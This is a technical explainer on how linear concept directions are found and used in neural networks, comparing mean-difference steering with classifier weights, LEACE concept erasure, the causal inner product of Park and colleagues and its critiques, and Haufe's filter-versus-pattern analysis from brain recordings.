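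The result also doesn't depend on the ordinary dot product, which the theorem uses to measure the length of u. If we measured length in some other way, the worst cases of the other directions would change in size but stay negative.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees that adding δ has a positive effect, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum size. An admissible w can be arbitrarily small, so the effect can be arbitrarily close to zero.

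The size of the effect depends on how well the model's readout separates the classes. Adding all of δ changes any linear score by wᵀδ, which is the gap between the classes' average scores. If the readout separates the classes clearly, this moves a typical example without the concept to the score of a typical example with it. The change has almost no effect when the readout barely separates them.

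The theorem also gives equal weight to readouts that are nearly useless. In the example with the interfering feature, where δ = (2, 0) and the within-class covariance has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the readout along (0.01, −1) has an AUROC of only 0.503, so a model that used it would hardly be using the concept.

A readout can detect the concept better than chance and still respond in the wrong direction when we add the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ. In this example Σ⁻¹δ points along (5, −4), and adding it lowers the score of a readout along (1, 2), which has an AUROC of 0.59. If the classes are Gaussian, no readout with an AUROC above 0.62 responds in the wrong direction. In the example with the small but consistent difference, where the variances are 4 and 0.0025, this limit rises to 0.76, which is as good as scoring with the mean difference itself. The extra safety of adding δ therefore matters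 much more when the variances are very unequal.

Nonlinearity is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes one linear readout with fixed weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, cite audits in which the effect of steering varied from input to input and sometimes reversed. Adding δ can never have the reverse effect on an admissible linear readout, so a reversal under mean-difference steering means one of the assumptions has failed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activation differences of individual training pairs point in similar directions and when the two classes are well separated along the mean-difference direction.

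Later work has cited the theorem with more confidence than this. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, restate Theorems 1 and 3 to justify steering with mean differences in models that process both images and text. They averaged the activation differences between images with and without a concept over 100 pairs, and added the result at full length. At the best layer, the six models then described the concept in an average of 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. The method was the same for all three kinds of concept, so these differences illustrate how little the theorem determines about the size of the effect.

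When Deng and colleagues subtracted an object's vector, the models mentioned the object less often, as expected. But in the deeper layers, the unnormalised probability of the object's name rose by a factor of a million or more. With a fixed linear readout, that probability could only have fallen. They suggest that the attention mechanism compensates by retrieving the missing information from the image again.

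The theorem doesn't cover side effects either. It concerns only the concept's readout score, and a push that raises this score may also change many other things about the output.

The theorem also does not imply that δ is free of confounded features. In the example of the watermarked photographs, a readout that detects only the watermark predicts the labels better than a constant guess, so it is admissible. The theorem therefore guarantees that adding δ raises the watermark score too. A later section describes how often this happens in practice.

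### If we know the readout

The strongest argument against δ starts from the same blog post, where Belrose notes that choosing the best push is trivial when we know w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unit vector u that maximizes wᵀu points in the direction of w.

We may also be able to guess w. Training rewards a network for using concepts accurately, and an accurate readout cancels interference for the same reason a good classifier does. If the readout resembles the discriminant direction, adding the classifier's weights is the most effective push of a given length. In the example with the interfering feature, suppose the readout is (5, −4). A push of length one along the readout raises the score by 6.40, while one along δ raises it by 5.

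This argument depends on what we hold fixed when we compare pushes. Under ordinary length, a one-unit push counts as equally large in every direction, even if the activations vary by hundreds of units in one direction and by a thousandth of a unit in another. We could instead measure a push u by how unusual it is for the data, using uᵀΣ⁻¹u. For a push along an axis uncorrelated with the others, this is the squared size of the push in standard deviations. The square root of uᵀΣ⁻¹u is the *Mahalanobis length* of the push.

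To find the best push at a fixed price, we maximise wᵀu while holding uᵀΣ⁻¹u constant. At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions are parallel, so w = kΣ⁻¹u for some number k. Multiplying by Σ gives

u ∝ Σw.

If w is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, then multiplying it by the covariance recovers the mean difference, Σw = δ. So even if the model detects the concept exactly as the best linear classifier would, adding the mean difference raises the classifier's score more than adding any other vector of the same Mahalanobis length.

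In the example, adding the mean difference δ = (2, 0), which has a Mahalanobis length of 1.49, raises the score by 10, or 6.71 per unit of length. Adding (5, −4), which has a length of 6.37, raises the score by 41, or 6.44 per unit. The mean difference therefore raises the score only 4% more per unit of length.

The choice of how to measure a push's length matters much more when the variances are very unequal. In the example with the small but consistent difference, the readout is (0.5, 40) and δ is (2, 0.1). A push along the readout raises the readout's score 16 times as much as a push along δ of the same ordinary length. If the two pushes have the same Mahalanobis length instead, the push along δ raises the score 12% more.

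### Which price is right

One reason to prefer the data-based penalty is that the later layers learned to process activations like those in the data. If the activations with and without the concept form clouds of the same shape, adding δ to every activation without the concept moves that cloud exactly onto the other. The edited activations are then, as a population, ones the model already handles.

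*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses a similar idea to choose the strength of a push rather than its direction. At each token position, it uses the largest strength that keeps the activation within a set Mahalanobis distance of the examples with the concept. If no strength meets this limit, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to those examples.

However, a change that is common in the data isn't always harmless. The data-based penalty is lowest in the directions where the data vary most, and that variation may come from nuisance features. Suppose the model's readout in the example is w = (1, 0), so that it doesn't correct for the interfering feature. The best push under this penalty is then Σw = (5, 4), which is the sum of (1, 0), pure concept, and (4, 4), pure interfering feature. The reply to the counter-argument therefore works only when the readout is close to the discriminant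 direction.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) penalises pushes in the opposite way. It penalises a direction more heavily if examples of nuisance classes vary along it, so directions with a small penalty under uᵀΣ⁻¹u can receive a large one.

A third option is to price a push by how much it changes the model's output. Wang and colleagues approximate the change in the predicted distribution over next tokens, measured by KL divergence, as ½uᵀGu. They compute the matrix G from the model itself, by taking the sensitivity of the output probabilities and tracing it back through the layers after the intervention. The best push is then G⁻¹q, where q is the gradient of the concept's score with respect to the activation. (In practice G is nearly singular, so they add a small constant before inverting it.)

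They tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared methods at strengths that changed the concept by the same amount, and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. The table gives the median ratio of each method's unwanted change to that of the output-based push, so a value above 1 means the method usually changed unrelated tokens more than the output-based push did.

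| Push | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Along the gradient q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Both simpler pushes caused more unwanted change, and neither was consistently better than the other. The two rows aren't directly comparable, because each covers only cases where that method and the output-based one both reached the target. Also, q was recomputed as the activation moved, while the mean difference stayed fixed. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. In their deepest layers, the advantage over the gradient was not significant.

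### Erasing a concept uses both directions

To erase a concept from an activation, we measure how much of it is present using the direction that best detects it, then remove that amount along the direction that changes it.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a concept *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. They prove that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same average activation, which for two classes means δ = 0. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality as before, since replacing each score with its class average gives a constant guess when all the class averages are equal.

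A map that sends x to Px + b therefore erases a binary concept if and only if Pδ = 0. Many maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It subtracts the overall mean μ, whitens the data, finds the component along the whitened mean difference, reverses the whitening on that component and subtracts the result from the original activation. For a binary concept, this simplifies to

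r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The paper whitens with the total covariance, which gives the same map because the weights differ only in scale.

The fraction is a score that measures the concept using the classifier's discriminant direction. LEACE removes the concept by subtracting the mean difference δ multiplied by this score.

In the patient example, δ is (1, 0) and the weights point along (5, −4). LEACE leaves each patient's age unchanged and replaces the blood pressure with the value we would expect from age. An orthogonal projection that deletes the component along δ would give every patient the same blood pressure. Both methods remove the information about the disease, but the projection also removes the link between blood pressure and age. If half the patients are sick, the mean squared change is 2.05 for LEACE and 5.25 for the projection.

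Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map minimises the mean squared change under every inner product, whereas the choice of a push depends on how we measure the size of a change. The condition Pδ = 0 applies separately to each entry of the new activation. Each entry is the closest approximation to the old one that has no correlation with the label, so it doesn't matter how we weight the entries against each other.

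They tested LEACE by erasing information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared it with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection. With two classes, SAL deletes the component along δ. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without any intervention and after erasing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, and SAL raised the loss more than LEACE in all seven models. The lack of a bias term in their version of SAL may also explain some of the difference.

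A practical drawback of LEACE is that it can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the patient example, a centred activation of (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. The fix was to mix in enough of SAL's projection to keep the total variance from rising.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class averages are equal, because AUROC depends on rankings and not on average loss. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. The averages are equal, but the AUROC is 0.9. This also limits Theorem 1. If we change −9 to −10, wᵀδ becomes negative, so adding δ lowers the score, even though the score still ranks an example with the concept above one without it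 90% of the time.

### When the labels are available

If we know the label of every example, we don't need to measure the concept. A later EleutherAI post derives *oracle LEACE* for this case. With balanced classes, it subtracts ½δ from each example with the concept and adds ½δ to each example without it. The formula no longer includes the covariance, which was needed only for detection. The edit is also smaller, with a mean squared change of 0.25 in the patient example.

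According to the post, this can make the concept easier to recover, because the edit depends on the label and can leave a nonlinear trace of it in the activation. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, because it computes its edit from the activation alone.

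### From erasing to switching

A common shortcut for erasing a concept is to delete the activation's component along the mean difference δ. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, so the shortcut is optimal for data that is already white. Apart from the centring, the two methods also agree whenever δ is an eigenvector of the covariance Σ, because Σ⁻¹δ then points along δ.

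Subtracting twice the component reflects the activation, which swaps the concept for its opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues apply the same doubling to LEACE and call the result LEACE-Switch. They prove that it reverses the covariance between activation and label with the smallest possible change.

They used each reflection to switch horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. The two worked about equally well on horses. The main difference between them is the covariance correction, so their effects on images of unrelated things show what it achieves. On FID, a measure of how much a set of images has changed, the plain reflection scored 42.7 for cows and LEACE-Switch scored 25.2. Pigs and dogs showed the same pattern, but pictures of legislators changed slightly less under the plain reflection.

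A reflection works in both directions, so both methods also turned motorcycles into horses. The MidSteer method avoids this. For one pair of concepts, its formula simplifies to

f(x) = x + (c₂ − c₁) · [c₁ᵀΣ_tot⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ_tot⁻¹c₁],

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activation with the labels of the old and new concepts. Each is a multiple of that concept's mean difference. The method again measures the old concept with an inverse-covariance direction and moves the activation along a direction without one. It switched horses as well as the other methods did and left motorcycles almost unchanged.

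When toxicity was switched to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, at the highest strength in the main results, MidSteer reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and LEACE-Switch reduced it to 0.346. The plain reflection raised it slightly, to 0.380. The reflection also lowered the average score for expressing four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while the other two methods left that score about the same.

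The covariance correction didn't always help. In a test that switched violence to peace in SDXL, with all methods at the same strength, the plain reflection raised the peace score from 71.8 to 96.5, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 54.5. MidSteer reached 94.0 and removed the most violence.

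## The causal inner product: choosing a geometry from the model's vocabulary

To turn a detecting direction into a steering direction, we need a way to measure the size of a change to the activations. The covariance of the activations provides one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives another from the model's vocabulary and calls it the *causal inner product*. Like the discriminant direction, it involves an inverse covariance matrix, but a different one.

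### From the last activation to the next word

A language model stores an *output vector* γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it takes the inner product of the final activation x with each of these vectors. The result, xᵀγ(y), is the token's *logit*. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the probability P(y) is proportional to exp(xᵀγ(y)). The total cancels when we compare two words:

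log[P("queen") / P("king")] = xᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a linear detector. Its score tells us how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king".

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences between the output vectors all point the same way, their common direction w detects the concept for every pair. w comes from the vocabulary alone, while a trained probe also depends on its training texts. If the French training texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also respond to gender, but w would not.

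A steering direction v should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds between words that differ in an unrelated concept, such as "roi" (French for "king") and "king". Adding v changes the first log-odds by a positive multiple of vᵀw and the second by a multiple of vᵀw′, where w′ is the detector for French. So v must satisfy vᵀw > 0 and vᵀw′ = 0, and the second condition must hold for every unrelated concept.

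### Why the outputs leave the inner product open

As with query and key vectors in attention, we can multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by (A⁻¹)ᵀ without changing any probabilities. This generally changes the angles between output-vector differences. With a suitable A, we could make the directions for gender and French perpendicular or nearly parallel.

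The training loss depends on the final activations and output vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for every version of these vectors that gives the same probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles between the vectors to be meaningful. Other parts of training, including the random starting weights, do depend on the coordinates. They suggest that an effect like this might explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in one of their models.

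### Concepts that can vary separately

Since the loss doesn't determine an inner product, "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" adds a requirement based on meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if we can change each one while holding the other fixed. Gender and the change from English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once.

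A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. If M is the matrix of the inner product, then wᵀMw′ = 0 for two such directions w and w′. We can then use v = Mw as a steering direction, because it meets the two conditions from before: vᵀw = wᵀMw is positive, and vᵀw′ = wᵀMw′ is zero.

Finding M by listing thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues make a statistical assumption. Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as the activation has entries, and that their directions w₁, w₂, … form a basis. Up to a constant, we can then write every output vector as

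γ(y) = s₁(y)w₁ + s₂(y)w₂ + …,

where s₁(y) is how strongly word y has the first concept. The assumption is that these strengths are uncorrelated when we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary. Learning that a random vocabulary entry is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the list of words, and it can hold even if the two concepts are correlated in actual text.

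Let V be the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Because the strengths are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish:

V = c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + c₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …,

where c₁ is the variance of s₁, and so on. Now let v₁ be the steering direction for the first concept, scaled so that v₁ᵀw₁ = 1. Its inner product with every other w is zero, so multiplying V by v₁ leaves only one term, Vv₁ = c₁w₁. Therefore

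v₁ = c₁V⁻¹w₁.

The steering direction is the detecting direction multiplied by the inverse covariance of the vocabulary. The matrix M = V⁻¹ is also a causal inner product for these concepts because w₂ᵀV⁻¹w₁ is a multiple of w₂ᵀv₁, which is zero.

V⁻¹ isn't the only possible choice of inner product. Orthogonality leaves one free positive number for each concept, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They pick the values that give the simple formula V⁻¹. The choice affects the lengths of concept vectors and the angles between combinations of concepts, but not the steering directions of the basis concepts, because the two conditions on v already determine those up to length.

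A four-word vocabulary illustrates the effect. Its output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 2) for "roi" and (3, 2) for "reine". The gender direction is w = (2, 0), and the direction for French is (1, 2). The covariance matrix V has rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25), so V⁻¹w = (2, −1).

Adding (2, −1) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding the detector w = (2, 0) also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it raises those of "roi" over "king" by 2, so it makes French more likely too.

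The assumptions are much harder to meet in a real model. LLaMA-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so the derivation requires 4,096 concepts, any two of which can vary independently.

### Two covariance matrices

The discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ and the steering direction V⁻¹w have similar formulas but different purposes. Multiplying the mean difference δ by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of activations across labelled texts, gives a detector. To turn a detector w into a displacement, we multiply it by V⁻¹, where V is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary.

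The proper counterpart of V⁻¹w is the displacement Σw from Haufe's identity. The two conversions compare as follows:

| | Using activations | Using the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of | Activations, over a set of texts | Output vectors, over all tokens |
| Displacement for detector w | Σw | V⁻¹w |
| Squared size of a push u | uᵀΣ⁻¹u | uᵀVu |
| A push is large if | It is unusual for the data | It changes the logits of different words unequally |

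The last two rows follow from the argument in the previous section. Adding u changes the logit of word y by uᵀγ(y), and the variance of this change across the vocabulary is uᵀVu. For a given variance, the detector's score rises most when u points along V⁻¹w.

The two conversions agree for every detector only if Σ is proportional to V⁻¹, which means that the activations vary most in the directions where the output vectors vary least. In the example, if Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), as in the earlier sections, then Σw = (10, 8), which is 65 degrees away from V⁻¹w = (2, −1).

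Both conversions remain consistent under the change of coordinates described above, so we can't use that test to choose between them. When applied to a trained classifier's discriminant direction, Haufe's conversion recovers δ, while the vocabulary conversion gives V⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ. These agree up to scale if Σ is a multiple of V⁻¹, but we have found no direct measurement of whether this is close to true in a language model.

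### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their proposal in 2023 and 2024 on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as verb to past tense or singular to plural. Others included male to female, country to capital, and four pairs of languages. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, so "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess", was excluded.

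They first checked whether each concept has a consistent direction. For each word pair, they averaged the output-vector differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference pointed along that average. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs were clearly better aligned for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

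Next, they computed the causal inner product between each pair of concepts. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or language pairs that share a language. Values were also larger between capitalisation and most of the language pairs, possibly because German capitalises all nouns.

The ordinary dot product unexpectedly gave similar results in LLaMA-2. The main differences were that it gave the change from common to rare words a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, and did not show the relation between English–French and other pairs involving French. In Gemma-2B, a newer model, the dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still did.

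In a detection test on a few hundred passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, the direction computed from pairs of French and Spanish words separated the final activations of the two languages, but the male–female direction did not. This shows that output vectors can provide a detector for activations without any training on activations.

The steering experiment used fifteen sentence beginnings, such as "Long live the", for which "king" was the most likely next word. It added increasing multiples of V⁻¹w to the final activation. The male–female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed those of "King" over "king". The capitalisation direction raised the second and barely changed the first, and the French–Spanish direction changed neither much. With the male–female direction, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the", and "king" eventually fell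 out of the top five.

These results provide less independent evidence than they seem to. By the softmax formula, adding a vector u changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by uᵀ(γ("King") − γ("king")), whatever the sentence, so we could calculate the change from the output vectors without running the model. When u = V⁻¹w, the change equals the causal inner product between the steered concept and one example of capitalisation. The steering plots therefore largely repeat the earlier finding that the concepts are orthogonal.

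Park and colleagues also checked the uncorrelatedness assumption by scoring every token in the vocabulary with V⁻¹w and V⁻¹w′, and found that the two scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts. This isn't independent evidence that such concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product, because the covariance of the scores is wᵀV⁻¹VV⁻¹w′ = wᵀV⁻¹w′, which is that same inner product. The experiments also didn't compare steering along V⁻¹w with steering along w or along a mean difference of activations, so they don't show that converting w to V⁻¹w improves steering.

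### Would random vectors look orthogonal too?

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016. So we would expect directions to be nearly perpendicular by chance, and whitening the vocabulary might make this even more common.

Critics raised this objection to a follow-up by the same group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to categories of words. The group's theory predicts, for example, that the whitened vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the whitened vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They found this pattern in Gemma-2B, whose activations have 2,048 entries.

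An online post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, reran their code on categories where the pattern shouldn't appear. One test used emotions, and another used five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. The nonsense categories produced the same right angles as the animals. Joy and sadness also looked orthogonal, although we might expect them to point in opposite directions.

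A longer version from December 2024, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, again found the same geometry after whitening, and explained why. If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the output vectors exactly orthogonal. Any hierarchy we invent then satisfies the predicted relations. In the post's example, the letters a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant".

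Real vocabularies are larger than the number of dimensions, so the relations no longer hold exactly. The critics argue that they still hold approximately, with errors of about 1/√n. A version published through ICLR in 2025 calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

One of the paper's authors pointed out in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language* that the plot of joy and sadness used the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, but never estimated one for joy. When both joy and sadness were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22. That is ten times the standard deviation for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so the two are not orthogonal in the way that random vectors are, and they aren't opposites either. The authors said the vectors need not point in opposite directions because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy"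 more likely.

The author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described some. Pairing each category with a random parent category gave cosines that differed from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't make every such pair orthogonal. But shuffling the output vectors among the words still gave right angles, because every word in "mammal" is also in "animal" and the two estimates therefore shared data. Estimating the two vectors from separate sets of words eliminated the right angles in the shuffled vocabulary but not in the real one.

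This is a good answer for hierarchies, because the shuffled control has the same dimension and whitening as the real vocabulary. It doesn't cover the 27 concepts in the original paper, which didn't compare them with whitened random vectors. Values near zero between those concepts are weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The larger values between related concepts are better evidence, since random vectors would rarely produce them.

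The reduced overlap between word frequency and other concepts is harder to interpret. Whitening shrinks any direction along which the whole vocabulary varies strongly, so it would reduce this overlap whether or not the concepts are separable in meaning.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes causal inner products between language concepts and treats a value near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, whereas Park and colleagues reasoned from separability to orthogonality. Many unrelated or meaningless directions are also nearly orthogonal, so inferring separability from a value near zero requires a random baseline.

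The critics also worry that if opposites are orthogonal, we can't steer both ways along one direction. Adding the joy vector, for example, wouldn't reduce the sadness component. This is less of a problem when we steer along the difference between the two vectors. According to the author's reply, the cosine between the sadness vector and sadness minus joy is 0.68, so steering along joy minus sadness reduces the sadness component.

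The method is also limited by its need for pairs of single words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that concepts such as truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious pairs. Even a suitable pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the other differences vary from pair to pair.

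### From logits to probabilities

In 2026 Park and colleagues criticised their own earlier steering test. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* points out that the log-odds between two words can stay the same while a third word takes probability from both. The original experiments contain a mild example. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", steering towards female raised "queen" relative to "king", but the most likely next word became "woman".

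The newer method replaces V with Vₓ, the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to each token at activation x. The original V counts every token equally, including those with almost no chance of appearing. With Vₓ, the measure of a small push u is ½uᵀVₓu, which is the final-layer version of the output-based measure in the previous section.

The best small push is Vₓ⁻¹w. Because Vₓ changes as the activation moves, the method recomputes it after each step, which gives a curved path. Park and colleagues prove that, among all final activations with a given probe score, the one that changes the output distribution least lies on this path, if such an activation exists.

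When the model is confident, Vₓ can be nearly singular. For instance, if almost all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the matrix contains almost no variation towards "mother". Park and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal, as in a ridge penalty. With this change, the path first makes the model less certain and can then continue towards the target.

The experiments tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with changes such as putting a verb in the third person and switching from English to French. The probes were either the mean difference δ of the final activations or the mean difference of the expected output vectors. The experiments compared adding each probe directly with following the curved path.

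Both approaches reached the target concept, but the curved path changed the probabilities of unrelated words less. In one sentence about what taxpayers pay "to build and", the curved path moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while adding a probe directly moved much of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

Adding the mean difference of activations directly also worked well for several concepts. It kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs nearly constant, which limited the effect on other words. It could still change their ranking, however. The mean difference is already a displacement, so adding it avoids the "type mismatch" that Park and colleagues warn about.

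### Earlier layers and practical benefits

The derivation of V⁻¹ assumes that the activation affects the output only through its inner products with the output vectors. This is true after the last layer, but at a middle layer, where researchers usually steer, the remaining layers first transform the activation nonlinearly. Park and colleagues did not address middle layers in their first paper, and the 2026 paper leaves them to future research. One way to extend the idea is to trace the output sensitivity back through the later layers, as Wang and colleagues did.

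In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) applied the vocabulary covariance to earlier layers anyway. For each pair of contrasting prompts, they subtracted one activation from the other and divided the difference by its length. They then summed the results. One version used ordinary length, and the other used √(uᵀVu), the length of a difference u under the causal inner product.

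In LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two versions gave nearly the same directions for truthfulness and utility, and both were close to the plain mean difference. The agreement was strongest from the middle layers onwards. Nguyen and Leng explain the match between the two versions by noting that the vocabulary's output vectors vary by similar amounts in most directions, so V is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the two lengths are nearly proportional.

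This is a weak test of the causal inner product, because both versions are weighted sums of the same activation differences, and changing the definition of length changes only the weights. Neither version multiplies a detector by V⁻¹. Their main benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model prefers true answers to tempting false ones. Their method averaged 62.3% across three model sizes, compared with 60.7% for principal component analysis, but these results don't compare the two definitions of length or include the mean difference.

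The shape of the vocabulary does matter when converting a detector into a steering direction. If V is close to a multiple of the identity, then V⁻¹w points almost the same way as w, so under the causal inner product the direction to add is roughly the detector itself. This fits the earlier finding that the ordinary dot product works fairly well in LLaMA-2. Haufe's conversion, Σw, would give the same answer for every detector only if the activation covariance Σ were also close to a multiple of the identity. Classifier weights and mean differences would then always point the same way, but in practice they usually don't, so the two conversions probably disagree in LLaMA-2. This evidence is indirect, and Nguyen and Leng's plot omits the most extreme 1% of directions at each end, which could still rotate some detectors considerably.

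A broader test also found no specific benefit from whitening. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) examined whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages, using 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening was statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.95) from a randomised control with the same spectrum, meaning the same set of variances. Any benefit from whitening there seems to have come from evening out the variances, which doesn't require knowing the directions in which the vocabulary varies.

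## Experiments in which the true concept direction is known

When an experimenter adds a concept to the data, they know its true direction, so we can check directly which estimate comes closer to it. We can't do this for truth or sentiment in a language model, because nobody knows the true directions for those concepts. The earliest clear account of the problem comes from brain imaging, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain areas involved in a task.

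### Filters and patterns in brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues contrast two uses of the same recordings. A surgeon who wants to cut without damaging a brain function needs the pattern, which shows where the signal appears. The designer of a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients needs the filter, which extracts the signal, because the aim is to decode the patient's mental state as accurately as possible, and this doesn't require knowing where the signal comes from. A surgeon who relied on the filter could cut tissue involved in the function and spare tissue that has nothing to do with it.

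In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel's weight is as large as the first's, although the second channel contains no signal. The same thing can happen over time. A classifier that detects a response to a stimulus may compare activity after the stimulus with activity before it, and so give a large weight to the period before the response began.

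Another example has noise in both channels. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the within-class covariance has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second, where the true value is zero. The discriminant direction is (1, 2), which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice the second channel to the first cancels much of the first channel's noise. The variance within a class falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the class averages stays at 3. Multiplying the weights by the covariance gives (0.42, 0), which correctly puts the signal in the first channel only.

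Haufe and colleagues then simulated 64 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each, trained logistic classifiers, and measured how well each weight vector correlated with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Multiplying the weight vectors by the data covariance raised all three correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label, which is the mean difference up to scale, also gave a correlation in that range.

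All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were similar in every repetition, so they would have passed a significance test. Sparsity didn't remove them, because subtracting the distractor required that corner.

In real recordings the true direction is unknown, but physics partly determines what it should look like. A small electrical source in the brain produces a smooth field on the scalp, so a correct map of one source should also be smooth. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the resting alpha rhythm from one person's scalp recordings. The field of the best-fitting single source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. These filters came from a method for finding rhythms rather than from a classifier, but the relation between filter and pattern is the same for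 any linear filter.

### How often are the weights misleading?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples were special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient and kept 38 good channels. They randomly assigned trials to two invented conditions, A and B, and added an artificial bump to the A trials. They varied the bump's strength from 1 to 8 times a measure of the noise, and the number of channels that received it from 2 to 38.

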